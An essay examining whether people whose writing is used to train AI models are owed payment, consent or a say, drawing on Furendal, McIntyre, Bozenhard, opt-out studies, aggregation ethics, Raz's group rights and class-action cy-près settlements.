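In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) makes a related argument, which begins with the problem that one person's data is practically worthless. Some companies help people sell their data, but most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month. He therefore suggests treating training data as a digital commons that belongs to everyone, and developers' use of it as a kind of enclosure, like the fencing of common land.

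Thomas Paine argued in the eighteenth century that because the earth was common property, people who lost access to it when it became private were owed compensation. He wanted to pay this as a grant to everyone at age 21. Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of basic income, similarly regards the taxes that would fund it as fees producers pay for using what everyone has received. Furendal applies this reasoning to AI companies.

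One objection is that a landowner who fences a field keeps other people out, but a developer that copies the web leaves it available to its rivals. Furendal considers a skeptic who compares data to a stream on which anyone may build a hydroelectric plant. Each plant's owner keeps the electricity it generates, and the water is still there for others to use.

Furendal replies that the first companies had an opportunity that won't return. High-quality human writing was abundant and easy to collect, but generative AI now fills the web with machine-written text and threatens the newspapers that supplied some of the best material. He also worried that training on machine-written text would make models collapse. That danger looks less serious now that developers successfully use trillions of tokens of synthetic text, although much of it is rewritten human work. His point about access is stronger.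 Copying a text doesn't use it up, but Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that publishers are restricting their sites to protect themselves from it, and that the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear from public view.

If the inheritance argument succeeds, it gives everyone a claim to compensation. Furendal says that the right would come from shared ownership of the commons, not from having written any of the data. The programmer's neighbor, who wrote nothing, would have the same claim as she does. Like Behrle's argument about interdependence, the inheritance argument also limits what the programmer can claim for herself, since she wrote her fix in a language she inherited, about software that other people designed.

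The philosopher Edwin Hettinger used similar reasoning against strong intellectual property rights, arguing that it seems unfair for only "the latest contributor" to receive a product's market value. The Acton Institute (2007), an American think tank, replied that voluntary sales in a free market could in principle give all earlier contributors their due. This reply works for the company that sold the programmer her keyboard, but not for the people who developed written language or for forum users who never sold anything.

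The argument also applies well beyond AI, since Furendal's own reasoning implies that a bakery relies on inherited knowledge too. The argument still holds, but it becomes a case for taxing wealth in general, perhaps more heavily where that wealth depends more on inherited knowledge. It also raises the question of who the heirs are. People all over the world wrote the text, so a basic income that the United States paid only to its own residents would leave most of them out.

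### Have contributors already had their return?

Developers can also reply that many people gave their work freely. Some did. A programmer who releases code under a permissive license, for example, lets anyone build on it with few conditions, and Kandpal and Raffel accept that such licenses arguably lessen the obligation to pay. But a person hasn't given her work away if someone else uploaded it without asking her, and Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan note that training data contains such works.

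Many other gifts had a narrower purpose. Furendal describes how Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, banned AI-generated answers and then sold AI developers access to the answers its users had written. When users complained, the company pointed to its terms of service, which many of them had accepted before anyone was thinking about training data. They had written their answers for free to help other programmers, which is weak evidence that they meant to donate them to an AI company.

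Other contributors received free services. This is a good reply to people who let a company train on their chats, because the company using their data gives them something in return. If a person's data would earn only $5 to $15 a month elsewhere, a useful chatbot may well be worth more to her. The reply is less convincing for people who wrote on the web. A developer whose crawler copied someone's personal blog gave her nothing for it. Reddit gave its users a place to talk and can say that they licensed their posts in return, but they agreed to this without knowing that Reddit would sell Google access to what they wrote.

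The last reply is that contributors benefit from the models. The programmer might now take a minute to fix a crash that would once have taken her a weekend, because a model learned from other people's posts. Williams compares AI companies to fertilizer companies, which sell a product that makes others more productive, but thinks an essential difference remains between scholars, who mostly don't work for profit, and the companies, which seek fortunes. The pursuit of profit isn't a reason to ignore the benefit, since a company can make a fortune by selling people something that helps them.

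But benefiting from a product as a customer doesn't count as payment for helping to supply it. A baker who sells bread to a farmer at the usual price still owes him for his wheat. The programmer gets the same service from a commercial chatbot, on the same terms, as someone who contributed nothing. Her claim is weaker against the developers of Olmo 3, who published their full training recipe and let anyone use the model. They didn't pay for her answer, but in return she can use a model that was also trained on other people's answers.

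## Does training on people's work require their consent?

The programmer has a complaint if the developer needed her permission to train on her post, even though she lost nothing. Her position is like that of the woman whose empty holiday house a man borrowed without asking.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein builds a theory on such harmless wrongs in *Beyond the Harm Principle*. In his best-known example, a stranger enters your house while you are at work and naps in your bed. He damages nothing, and you never find out. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because it was up to you who slept there. Ripstein concludes that liberals should give up the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's idea that the state may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle" that protects each person's independence.

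The small size of an intrusion does not excuse it. A stranger would need permission to nap in someone's bed even for a minute, and if he did so without permission in a million people's beds, he would wrong a million people. Similarly, if a developer needed permission to train on people's posts, training without it would wrong each person, however little their posts affected the model.

But the example works only because the bed is yours. A neighbor who likes the color of your front door and paints his own to match has also used something of yours without asking, and you have no complaint. So the programmer has to show that she had a right over this particular use of her post, not just that she wrote it.

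Someone who asks a chatbot about her divorce lets the company see the conversation so that it can answer her. If the company then trains on the conversation without asking, it uses her words for a purpose she didn't agree to. So she has a strong claim to be asked, though her claim to payment is weak. People who published on the open web have a harder case, because they invited strangers to read what they wrote. They need a reason to think that the invitation didn't extend to training.

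### Theft and learning

*AI Art is Theft* (2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labor theft. The philosopher Shoemaker argued against the charge of theft that same year. Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) describes two of Shoemaker's points. The first is that a trained model contains statistical patterns rather than copies of the pictures it learned from. The second is that human artists also learn from other people's work and imitate their styles. If artists had a right to forbid that, art students would need permission to study paintings in a museum.

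The point about copies doesn't hold for books that a model has memorized, and their authors can make an ordinary complaint about copying. The programmer can't make that complaint about the model's answers. The developer did copy her post when it collected the training data, but *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) rejects the idea that unauthorized copying is wrong in itself. That seems right, since a browser copies every page a reader opens and search engines copy whole sites. The paper also warns against inferring a property right from something's value alone, so the programmer can't rely on how useful her post was either.

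In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) makes a broader case for training on public material. He argues that anyone who can lawfully read something on the web may analyze it and build on it, and that people shouldn't lose that freedom because they use AI. Publishers have never controlled everything that happens to their work after they release it. In the early twentieth century, a publisher printed a notice in a book forbidding anyone to sell it for less than a dollar, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the publisher. Perault also warns that if developers needed permission, large companies could afford the licenses but startups couldn't.

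Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would gain if training data stayed free. Many of the publishers on the other side hope to sell that data, so both sides have a financial interest. The concern about startups may be justified, but it is about the consequences of requiring permission and doesn't show that contributors have no right to be asked.

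The freedom to learn matters mainly because people need it to think for themselves. Making someone ask permission to learn from a book would interfere with her mind, but making a company ask permission to train a model would interfere with how it makes a product. People do go on to learn from the product, as Perault could point out, but students also learn from textbooks, and that doesn't entitle a textbook publisher to use whatever it likes without permission.

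### McIntyre's two arguments

In "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026), the paper Bozenhard was responding to, the philosopher James McIntyre tries to base a right on this difference. The right would have to stop developers from training on people's work without also stopping people from learning from it.

In his first argument, McIntyre supposes that creators have something like a patent in their work. A copyright mainly prevents copying, but a patent lets an inventor stop others from using the invention at all. A right that strong would seem to forbid human learning too, but McIntyre argues that a person's freedom of thought typically outweighs it. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right when a developer trains on her work. The argument works even if humans and machines learn in the same way, because it depends only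 on who or what is learning.

However, creators must have the patent-like right to begin with, and McIntyre ends up doubting that they do. If the programmer had such a right over her fix, she could forbid a repair technician to charge customers for applying it, or a magazine to explain it in different words. Freedom of thought wouldn't obviously protect the technician, since he is selling a service, but he does nothing wrong by using what he read on a public forum.

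McIntyre prefers his second argument, which compares websites to art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photography. Similarly, a website's owner may let people read it but keep out crawlers that collect training data. This argument doesn't require anyone to own a style or a fact. It also explains why ignoring a site's robots.txt file could be wrong even where it is legal.

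The right belongs to the gallery, not the painter. McIntyre thinks creators can sometimes use their leverage to negotiate protections with the owners. Bozenhard replies that a few famous artists might manage this, but most depend on galleries and large platforms to find an audience. Platforms can also change their rules or train models themselves. Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An artist who objects can leave but would lose her audience.

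Platforms' authority over the posts is also open to doubt. When the social network X tried to use its terms of service to stop the company Bright Data from collecting public data, a court held the terms unenforceable. As Perault explains, the court was concerned that platforms would otherwise control data they don't own. If the court was right, the gallery argument is weakest for most casual contributors, because they post on large platforms rather than their own sites.

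McIntyre's argument also leaves out many cases. A gallery with no sign about photography hasn't forbidden it, and a picture that someone copies to another website loses whatever protection it had on the original site.

### Inspirational responsibility

Bozenhard looks for a right that belongs to creators themselves, and begins with what he calls inspirational responsibility, the idea that people are answerable for how they use other people's work. Critics praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and they blame plagiarists for failing to credit their sources. Even someone who only reads a book of misogynistic jokes can sometimes reasonably be asked why. An AI model isn't a person, so nobody can hold it responsible in this way. Bozenhard argues that this responsibility keeps creative practices healthy by encouraging originality, credit and trust, and that this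 gives a reason to restrict machine training but not human learning.

This is a real difference between a model and an art student, but it's less clear why it would create a right to be asked. Suppose a company builds a spelling checker by counting the words in a million published books. No one can praise or blame the spelling checker for how it engages with literature, yet few people would think the company needed permission from every author.

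The people who train a model are also responsible for what they do. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that it would spread responsibility across too many of them. But the developer is a single company that decided what to collect and can give its reasons. If it trained on an artist's work to sell imitations of her style, it is as answerable as a human imitator. Bozenhard acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out what property right could follow from his idea.

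None of these arguments establishes that a developer must ask before it learns anything from a public post. A duty to respect refusals is easier to defend. Finding and asking everyone who ever posted on a forum would be a huge burden, and the programmer's interest in being asked may be too slight to justify it. But once she has said no in a way the developer can easily check, respecting her wishes takes very little effort, so her refusal can bind the developer even if it had no duty to seek her out. If she says nothing, she hasn't consented, but the developer may not have needed her consent.

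### What would a person be agreeing to?

Asking people first wouldn't solve everything, because consent normally requires knowing what one is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that generative AI makes this very difficult. A voice actor might let a company train a model on her recordings to make audiobooks, but the same model could produce a political endorsement or hate speech in her voice. She can't agree to each use in advance because nobody can foresee everything a model will produce.

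People sometimes consent to uses they can't foresee. A programmer who releases code under a permissive license accepts that strangers will use it for purposes she hasn't thought of. The unpredictability of AI is therefore a better argument against inferring consent from posts written in 2009, when their authors had no idea that models like these would exist, than against asking people for consent now.

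Consent is also difficult because one person's data often reveals something about others. Pistilli and Trevelin recall how the American retailer Target learned to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, and later found out that she was pregnant. Target could recognize the pattern in her shopping only because it had other customers' records. Even if those customers had given permission, it could not have replaced hers. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen treats such relations between people as central to what data is. Ordinary writing raises the same problem, since a woman who posts about her brother's illness can consent for herself but not for him.

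Withdrawing consent is also hard. A developer can delete a page from its collection and leave it out of the next model, but it can't easily remove the page's influence from a model it has already trained. Complete removal would mean retraining the model, which costs too much to do for one person. A contributor whose influence is tiny may not care about removing it. But someone whose voice or distinctive style a model can imitate has good reason to care, and she needs to be able to refuse before training starts.

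### What creative workers said

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 professionals whose work might end up in training data what they wanted, in interviews of about an hour each. The group included seven artists or designers, six writers, and seven developers or engineers. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers, and their average age was about 29. The researchers found them through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. A sample like this can show people's reasons but not how common those reasons are in a profession, and it excludes people who only post casually.

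Almost all of the workers wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and all wanted compensation, though many employees thought their salary covered work they did while employed. Those who didn't think consent was necessary said their employer owned what they produced. One software engineer said he and his colleagues couldn't really refuse if their company wanted to use their code. A worker who would risk her job by saying no hasn't freely agreed, even if she has signed a form.

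Payment wouldn't have satisfied everyone. One product designer didn't mind a company training on his work for his employer, but he would be angry if it made money from personal projects he cared about. He also hated the thought of a far-right group generating images with a model trained on his work. His complaint is about control over how people use his work, so a claim to consent can't simply be converted into a claim to payment.

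Several people also expected to change their minds as AI improved. One engineer was fairly comfortable with training on his code while the tools were weak, but said he'd be much more reluctant once they could threaten his job prospects. Models have become far better at programming since then. Permission he gave then could now allow his code to help train a model that replaces him, so asking once isn't enough if the developer keeps using the work for new models.

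### Who opts out?

European law mostly leaves it to rightsholders to refuse, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to identify and respect those refusals. On websites, a refusal is usually an instruction in robots.txt.

Few websites opt out of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda's software visited about 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that 45,837 of them, or about one in 75, had opted out (Lawenda 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These are probably underestimates, because the list of sites came from Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use for training, and left out sites that block the archive's crawler. In Slovakia, where Lawenda could also check a random sample of registered domains, lists drawn from Common Crawl missed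 about a third of the opt-outs.

The other sites' owners do not necessarily consent. When a hosting or e-commerce company opts its customers out by default, between 60% and 95% of their sites have the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch it on themselves. Customers of different companies may differ somewhat in their opinions about AI, but hardly enough to explain this gap, and most have probably never looked at the setting.

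Lawenda calls this "delegated consent," because a company makes the choice for its users. Such defaults account for 78% of Czech opt-outs but only 15% to 20% of German ones. Excluding them, about 0.8% of Czech sites and about 0.6% of German sites opt out, so most of the apparent difference between the countries disappears. Perault thinks platforms shouldn't set opt-outs for their users, because users should decide for themselves. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to platforms that allow training by default.

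Large sites refuse much more often than typical ones. Lawenda cites an audit of three AI training collections by Longpre and colleagues, which found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined about 11.6 million pairs of images and text from the 50 biggest sources in a training collection. About 47% of the pairs came from sites that completely shut out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. No site that mentioned Google's image crawler shut it out completely. Many site owners are therefore willing to let a search engine copy their pages but object to an AI developer doing the same. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who publishes openly has agreed to every kind of copying.

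The choice isn't always so clear, because some crawlers collect pages for several purposes at once. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent system, notes that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from such bots, and that blocking them can make a site harder to find. A small business may therefore allow training only to stay visible in search results. The original robots.txt format also can't verify a crawler's identity. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected the file, and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots disguised themselves.

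Some authors also refuse in plain words. According to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels have a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force. Perault argues that developers shouldn't have to interpret such language and need standard signals that software can read. That was reasonable when crawlers could only follow simple instructions, but a company whose model can discuss a novel can't credibly claim that its software is unable to understand the copyright page.

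### Opting in, opting out and deciding together

Under an opt-in rule, developers could train only on the work of people who had agreed. This would protect people who have never heard of AI training. But if so few site owners change a setting to refuse, probably few people would take the trouble to agree either, even if they had no objection. Developers would lose most of the public web and nearly all work by people who are dead or can't be traced. Big platforms would lose the least, because they could add the agreement to the terms users must accept to keep their accounts.

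An opt-out rule keeps public writing available for training, but contributors have to know about the training and refuse before it begins. It also works badly for anyone who doesn't control the website they post on. The programmer can't edit the forum's robots.txt file, so she would have to persuade the forum's owner to do it, along with the owner of any other site that has copied her post.

Contributors could also decide together. SAG-AFTRA, a union that represents American screen actors, has made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Under these deals, actors can opt in or out and have some say over how a company uses their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin think it's unclear how much protection this gives them. A union can refuse terms that an individual actor would be afraid to refuse. But a majority could agree to something that some members strongly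 oppose. Those members would then be no better off than the customers of a platform that decides for everyone, except that they can vote out their representatives.

The right rule probably depends on the material. Developers should ask before training on private conversations, because people shared them for another purpose and the company can already contact them. An opt-out is defensible for public posts if the author of the post can use it, not just the site's owner. Employees need someone to negotiate for them, because they have little chance to refuse when asked one at a time.

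### American law and the learnright

In the United States, courts are still working out when training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) describes how "market dilution" has entered the debate. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office suggested that training may infringe copyright if a model's output dilutes the market for similar works, even if it doesn't closely resemble any of them. A month later, Judge Vince Chhabria made a similar argument in California, although he ruled for Meta because the writers suing it hadn't produced enough evidence. Some developers have since settled copyright claims, which compensates the claimants but leaves open whether the developers needed permission. Even if courts accept the dilution argument, it will mostly help people who sell their work, which the programmer never did.

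In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a new law that would give copyright holders a "learnright," an exclusive right to license their work for AI training. Human readers wouldn't need a license. Pasquale and colleagues argue that machines should be treated differently because AI systems can process vast amounts of information far faster and more cheaply than people can.

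Contributors wouldn't have to negotiate with each developer. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* suggests a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties from radio stations and venues and distributes them to songwriters and publishers. Alternatively, creators could choose brokers to make deals for them, and supply and demand would set the price.

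Malone's main argument is about incentives. He told MIT Sloan that without something like learnright laws, people would probably have much less reason to create new content. This is plausible for a news site that loses its readers to chatbots. But it can't justify payment for work that already exists, since no incentive can change what people wrote ten years ago, and it doesn't apply to people who never wrote for money. It also gives a reason to create a new right because the right would be useful, but doesn't show that developers have already violated one.

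A learnright would earn the programmer almost nothing for a 300-word post if supply and demand set the price. But it would let her refuse to have the post used for training, unless she had already signed the right away in the forum's terms of service.

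## Can a group hold a claim that no member holds alone?

If the programmer is owed anything for her post, it is probably a few cents or a few dollars. A developer that owes a billion people a dollar each owes a billion dollars in total, even though each claim hardly seems worth pressing and the developer might think it has better uses for the money.

Many small interests could obligate a developer in two ways. Each contributor might have a small claim of her own, and the group's claim would be the sum of these. Or the contributors might hold one claim together, even if none of them has a claim individually. If no contributor is owed anything individually, only a joint claim could obligate the developer.

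### Do small claims add up?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this through rescue cases. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five others may flip a coin, which gives everybody an equal chance. He reasoned that none of the five stands to lose more than the one does, and nobody suffers the combined loss of all five. He likewise thought that fifty people's mild headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

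Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that nobody thinks fifty people's headaches add up to anyone having a migraine. The claim is that the headaches might together be as bad as a migraine. Someone who would rather have one migraine than fifty headaches over her lifetime already understands that comparison, and it still makes sense when the headaches are spread across fifty people. Taurek also thought that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

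Many philosophers agree with Parfit about the five strangers but don't want any number of headaches to outweigh a death. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) examines T. M. Scanlon's attempt to hold both views. Scanlon held that moral principles must be justifiable to each person separately, which rules out appealing to a total. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. Ann's claim balances Bob's, and Carol can complain that a coin toss would treat her as if she weren't there, so her claim breaks the tie. Scanlon added that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it.

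Zhang points out that a lottery weighted by numbers would also take account of Carol, and that the tiebreaker gives no stronger reason to save a billion people than to save two. Scanlon also never explained what makes one harm relevant to another. He later admitted that this part of his book satisfied him least.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a smaller claim counts against a larger one. It counts if the person who holds it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could want it to come before the strongest competing claim. A man may use his own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532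 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers and about 5% would let headaches outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers.

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) defends adding up harms across people. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches must be worse than a death. Norcross thinks most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, and higher limits mainly provide convenience, yet few people think the government must impose the lower limit. Some of the victims are children and pedestrians, so the trade can't be defended just by saying that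 drivers accept the risk in return for the convenience.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's argument that ignoring small benefits can also hurt everybody if people do it often enough. Suppose we would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a million people each get one turn to receive the year, each gains a year but misses 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Similarly, if a thousand companies each owed the programmer a dollar for her contribution and each dismissed the debt as trivial, she would lose a thousand dollars.

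Limits on adding up claims also have strange effects when groups merge. Joe Horton argues that on any view with such limits, either a losing group can become the winner by gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival gains, or two losing groups can beat two winning ones once each pair combines. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart denies that this is fatal. But it would be awkward if what a developer should do depended on whether someone counted its contributors as one group or several.

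### A billion claims of one dollar

Suppose a developer could either divide a billion dollars among a billion contributors or spend it on medical treatment that would save a thousand lives, at $1 million a patient. The contributors' claims to a dollar each don't count at all on Voorhoeve's test, because nobody could decently choose to keep a dollar rather than save a stranger's life.

Full aggregation probably leads to the same choice. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares minor harms with tiny risks of death, and we can use that comparison to estimate roughly how many small benefits equal a life. Suppose a typical contributor would accept an extra one-in-ten-million risk of dying to gain a dollar, perhaps by driving across town for a discount. If a billion people did this, about a hundred would die. By that measure, a dollar for each of a billion people is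 worth about a hundred lives, far fewer than the treatment would save. The two views conflict only if the treatment is much less effective. If the billion dollars would save just one patient, full aggregation favors the contributors, while Voorhoeve's view still favors the patient.

Both answers assume, however, that the money is the developer's to give. Voorhoeve considers only how public bodies should relieve harms that arise naturally, and in those cases nobody already owns the resources. A man who owes his neighbor a dollar can't cancel the debt by giving the dollar to a hospital, even if it does far more good there. If the developer owes contributors the money, the patients' need may be a reason for the contributors to give it up, or for a government to tax it, but it doesn't show that the developer never owed it.

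Suppose the only alternative to paying the contributors is to pay the billion dollars as profit to a million shareholders, $1,000 each. If everyone is equally well off, a rule that always put the largest individual interest first would favor the shareholders. It would also imply that their case would be stronger if only a thousand of them got a million dollars each, which is hard to believe. Voorhoeve's test avoids this result, because a person may plausibly keep her own dollar even if giving it up would get a comfortable stranger $1,000. The contributors' dollars therefore count, and they add up to a billion, the same total as the shareholders'. If the contributors are poorer on average, the money does more good if it goes to them. Philosophers limited aggregation to protect people with a great deal at stake, such as the patient, so a company can't use those limits to defend its profit.

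But the same calculation would support giving the money to a billion people who had never written a word, so it shows only where money would do good, not who is owed it. Parfit wrote of pains too slight to matter morally, "No number of zeroes could amount to one." Similarly, a billion small debts can add up to a large one, but adding can't create a debt if each person is owed nothing.

### Raz's collective rights

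The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a kind of right that a group can have even though no member's interest would be enough to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes his three conditions, which are roughly these:

- People's interests justify holding someone else to be under a duty.
- What the right secures is a public good, which matters to people because they belong to the group.
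- No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good, in this sense, is available to everyone in the group, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. The encyclopedia's example is a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways isn't enough to oblige the city to build them, but the interest of all its pedestrians might be.

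Contributors easily meet the third condition because it requires each person's stake to be small, though that smallness weakens most of the programmer's other arguments. The second condition is a serious obstacle to payment, because a dollar that goes to one contributor is not available to anyone else. Raz's account therefore can't give contributors a collective right to a billion separate dollars.

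It could give them a right to something they would all use, such as a public register where people could check whether a developer had trained on their work. The programmer's curiosity about one post would hardly oblige a company to build one, but the same interest among hundreds of millions of people might, and one person's search wouldn't interfere with another's. Whether the register meets the first condition depends on how much people would gain from knowing and how much it would cost. Raz accepted that the number of people affects both whether a group has a right and how strong that right is, so someone who rejects adding up small interests will also object to his collective rights.

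Raz's conditions also depend on people's interests, not on what they gave. A photographer who has never posted a picture might want to search the register in case someone else uploaded her work. If no developer had used it, she would not be a contributor, but she would have much the same interest in the register as contributors do. People therefore do not hold a collective right of this kind in return for contributing, although most may have an interest in it because they contributed.

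*Group rights and shared interests* argues that Raz's conditions don't produce a group right, because sharing an interest doesn't make it weightier. The paper accepts that enough small interests might together justify a duty, but holds that the matching rights belong to each person separately if each enjoys the benefit separately. Contributors do seem to benefit separately from the register, since each would look up her own work. Each might then have an individual right that a developer must satisfy only when enough contributors have one. If so, the programmer could give up her own right, but a majority of contributors couldn't give it up for her.

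Another, less convincing objection in the paper is that a jointly held right would need every one of its holders, so cyclists would lose their right to a cycle path whenever one of them moved away. Raz's conditions require that enough people share the interest, not that any particular person does, just as ten people can lift a piano together when eight would have been enough.

### Strangers at a bus stop

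Contributors have no constitution, officers or common plan, and most don't know they are contributors. Peter French distinguishes organizations such as the Red Cross, which remain the same as members come and go, from mere collections such as the people waiting at a bus stop. He thinks a mere collection has no rights beyond those of its members. Wikipedia's editors, with their shared rules and purpose, are something like an organization. The people whose reviews and posts a developer copied are much more like a mere collection.

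Whether a bus queue can have a right of its own depends partly on what rights are for. The choice theory says that having a right means controlling whether someone else must perform a duty. Adina Preda accepts this theory and concludes that only groups with a procedure for making decisions can hold rights. The interest theory, which Joseph Raz held, requires only that the duty serve the right-holder's interests, so the queue can qualify even if its members have never met.

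The interest theory seems better suited to people who might be owed a duty. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) discusses harms such as climate change, which masses of people produce without any way to decide together or any intention to act together. It is hard to hold such a crowd responsible because it can't act as one, and Kahn argues that its members have duties to help create institutions that can. Contributors, however, are the ones who might be owed a duty, and it would fall on the developer, which can act. Contributors do need some organization to use a collective right, since a crowd can't accept an offer or choose between a register and some other benefit, but it doesn't follow that they need one to have the right.

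### Who is in the group?

The narrowest group is the people whose writing a developer actually used. A claim to payment fits this group, because someone whose work wasn't used has given the developer nothing to pay for. But it is nearly impossible to determine who belongs to the group. Developers filter out most of the text they collect, so a person can belong for one model and not the next, without ever finding out.

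A wider group would include everyone who writes a language. Speakers of a small language might share an interest in models that work well in it, which is closer to the kind of public good Raz had in mind. The encyclopedia's discussion of linguistic minorities suggests that the size of the group should matter, given what it costs to provide for each language. But people who speak the language and never write it have the same interest, so there is no good reason to exclude them. People belong to this group because they need the language, whether or not their own text reached a model.

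The widest group that could hold the claim is humanity. This fits Furendal's argument that training data is a commons, but it makes contributors irrelevant as a separate class. *Group rights and shared interests* also points out that people can't jointly hold a right against one of themselves, since that person would then have a right against herself. A developer's owners and engineers belong to humanity, and most of them have probably contributed training data by posting online. The best answer is that the duty falls on the company, which is a separate legal entity and not one of the people who hold the right.

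The right boundary for the group depends on what people are claiming. Contributors can't switch between the three groups within one claim, for example by counting everyone alive to make the claim look large and then dividing the money among published authors.

### When each share is 25 cents

Courts already deal with losses too small for any one person to sue over alone. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all members who don't opt out. If individual shares are too small to pay out, a court may approve a cy-près award, which goes to organizations whose work benefits the members indirectly. Courthouse News translates the French legal phrase behind the name as "as near as possible."

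In a case that a federal appeals court decided in August 2026, users accused Google of storing their locations after they had switched off its "Location History" setting. The class had about 247.7 million members, roughly three-quarters of the US population. Without admitting liability, Google agreed to change its practices and pay $62 million, or 25 cents per member before costs. Ordinary members received no money. The lawyers received $18.6 million, and $42.64 million went to 21 nonprofits with a record of working on internet privacy.

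In *In re Google Location History Litigation* (Clifton and Forrest, 2026), Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, approved the cy-près settlement. The objectors had predicted that only 1.5% of the class would file claims, which would have given each claimant less than $17 and everybody else nothing. Processing the claims could have cost up to $8.2 million. Judge Forrest dissented, arguing that cy-près is appropriate only if the money can't be distributed, which nobody had shown. MLex's *Google location data case settlement gets OK from US appeals court* (2026) quotes the majority conceding that reaching people who hadn't filed claims might have been technically feasible.

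The same court had earlier upheld a cy-près award in a case against Facebook, where dividing $6.5 million among 3.6 million people would have given each about $1.80. Contributors with one-dollar claims might therefore never be paid, unlike the authors in Anthropic's book settlement, whose claims were large enough to pay individually.

These cases undermine the excuse that a claim is too small to matter. A company may have to pay millions of dollars even though no one person lost enough to hire a lawyer, and the size of each share affects only where the money goes. But a class action only combines rights that its members already have. *Group rights and shared interests* uses class actions as an example of individual rights that people enforce together. The judges also found only that the settlement was fair and did not decide that Google had wronged anyone.

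It is also doubtful that a cy-près award pays class members what they are owed. The Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* recounts Justice Clarence Thomas's argument in an earlier Google case that such awards give absent class members no relief. If Google owed each user a quarter, he was surely right, because a debtor can't repay his neighbor by giving to a hospital. But if Google owed users better protection of their privacy, which is much more like a public good, then money for privacy groups comes close to providing it. Cy-près therefore suits Raz's collective rights better than it suits a billion separate debts. An AI developer's payment to Wikipedia might satisfy its volunteers' shared interest in keeping the encyclopedia going, but it wouldn't pay a novelist for her book.

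Someone also has to speak for the group. Clearview AI collected photographs of people from public websites and used AI to build a search engine for faces. To settle a class action, it agreed to give the people in its database what amounted to a 23% stake in the company. Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares, each member in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, complained that the deal effectively made people endorse the activity they were suing over. An appeals court had no objection in principle to paying them with a stake, or to the unequal shares, since state laws differ. But it threw out the settlement in July 2026 because, as Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, every representative who approved it came from one of the favored states, and nobody had represented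 the people with one share. Forum users would be in much the same position if novelists, who have stronger legal claims, negotiated for everyone whose writing a developer had used.

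## Does contributing data earn a say over AI?

Someone who finds her face in Clearview's search engine may care more about who can search for her than about how many shares in the company she gets. People whose writing was used to train AI models might think their contribution has earned them a say in similar decisions about AI. But people can also have a claim to a say because a decision affects them or puts them under someone else's power.

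The people who contribute data to AI may not be the people it affects most. A retired engineer with a secure pension may have answered thousands of questions on programming forums, but never use AI or expect it to change his life much. A translator who has never posted anything online may lose her job to a model. If contributing earns a say, the engineer should have one and the translator shouldn't, but if being affected earns it, her claim is much stronger than his.

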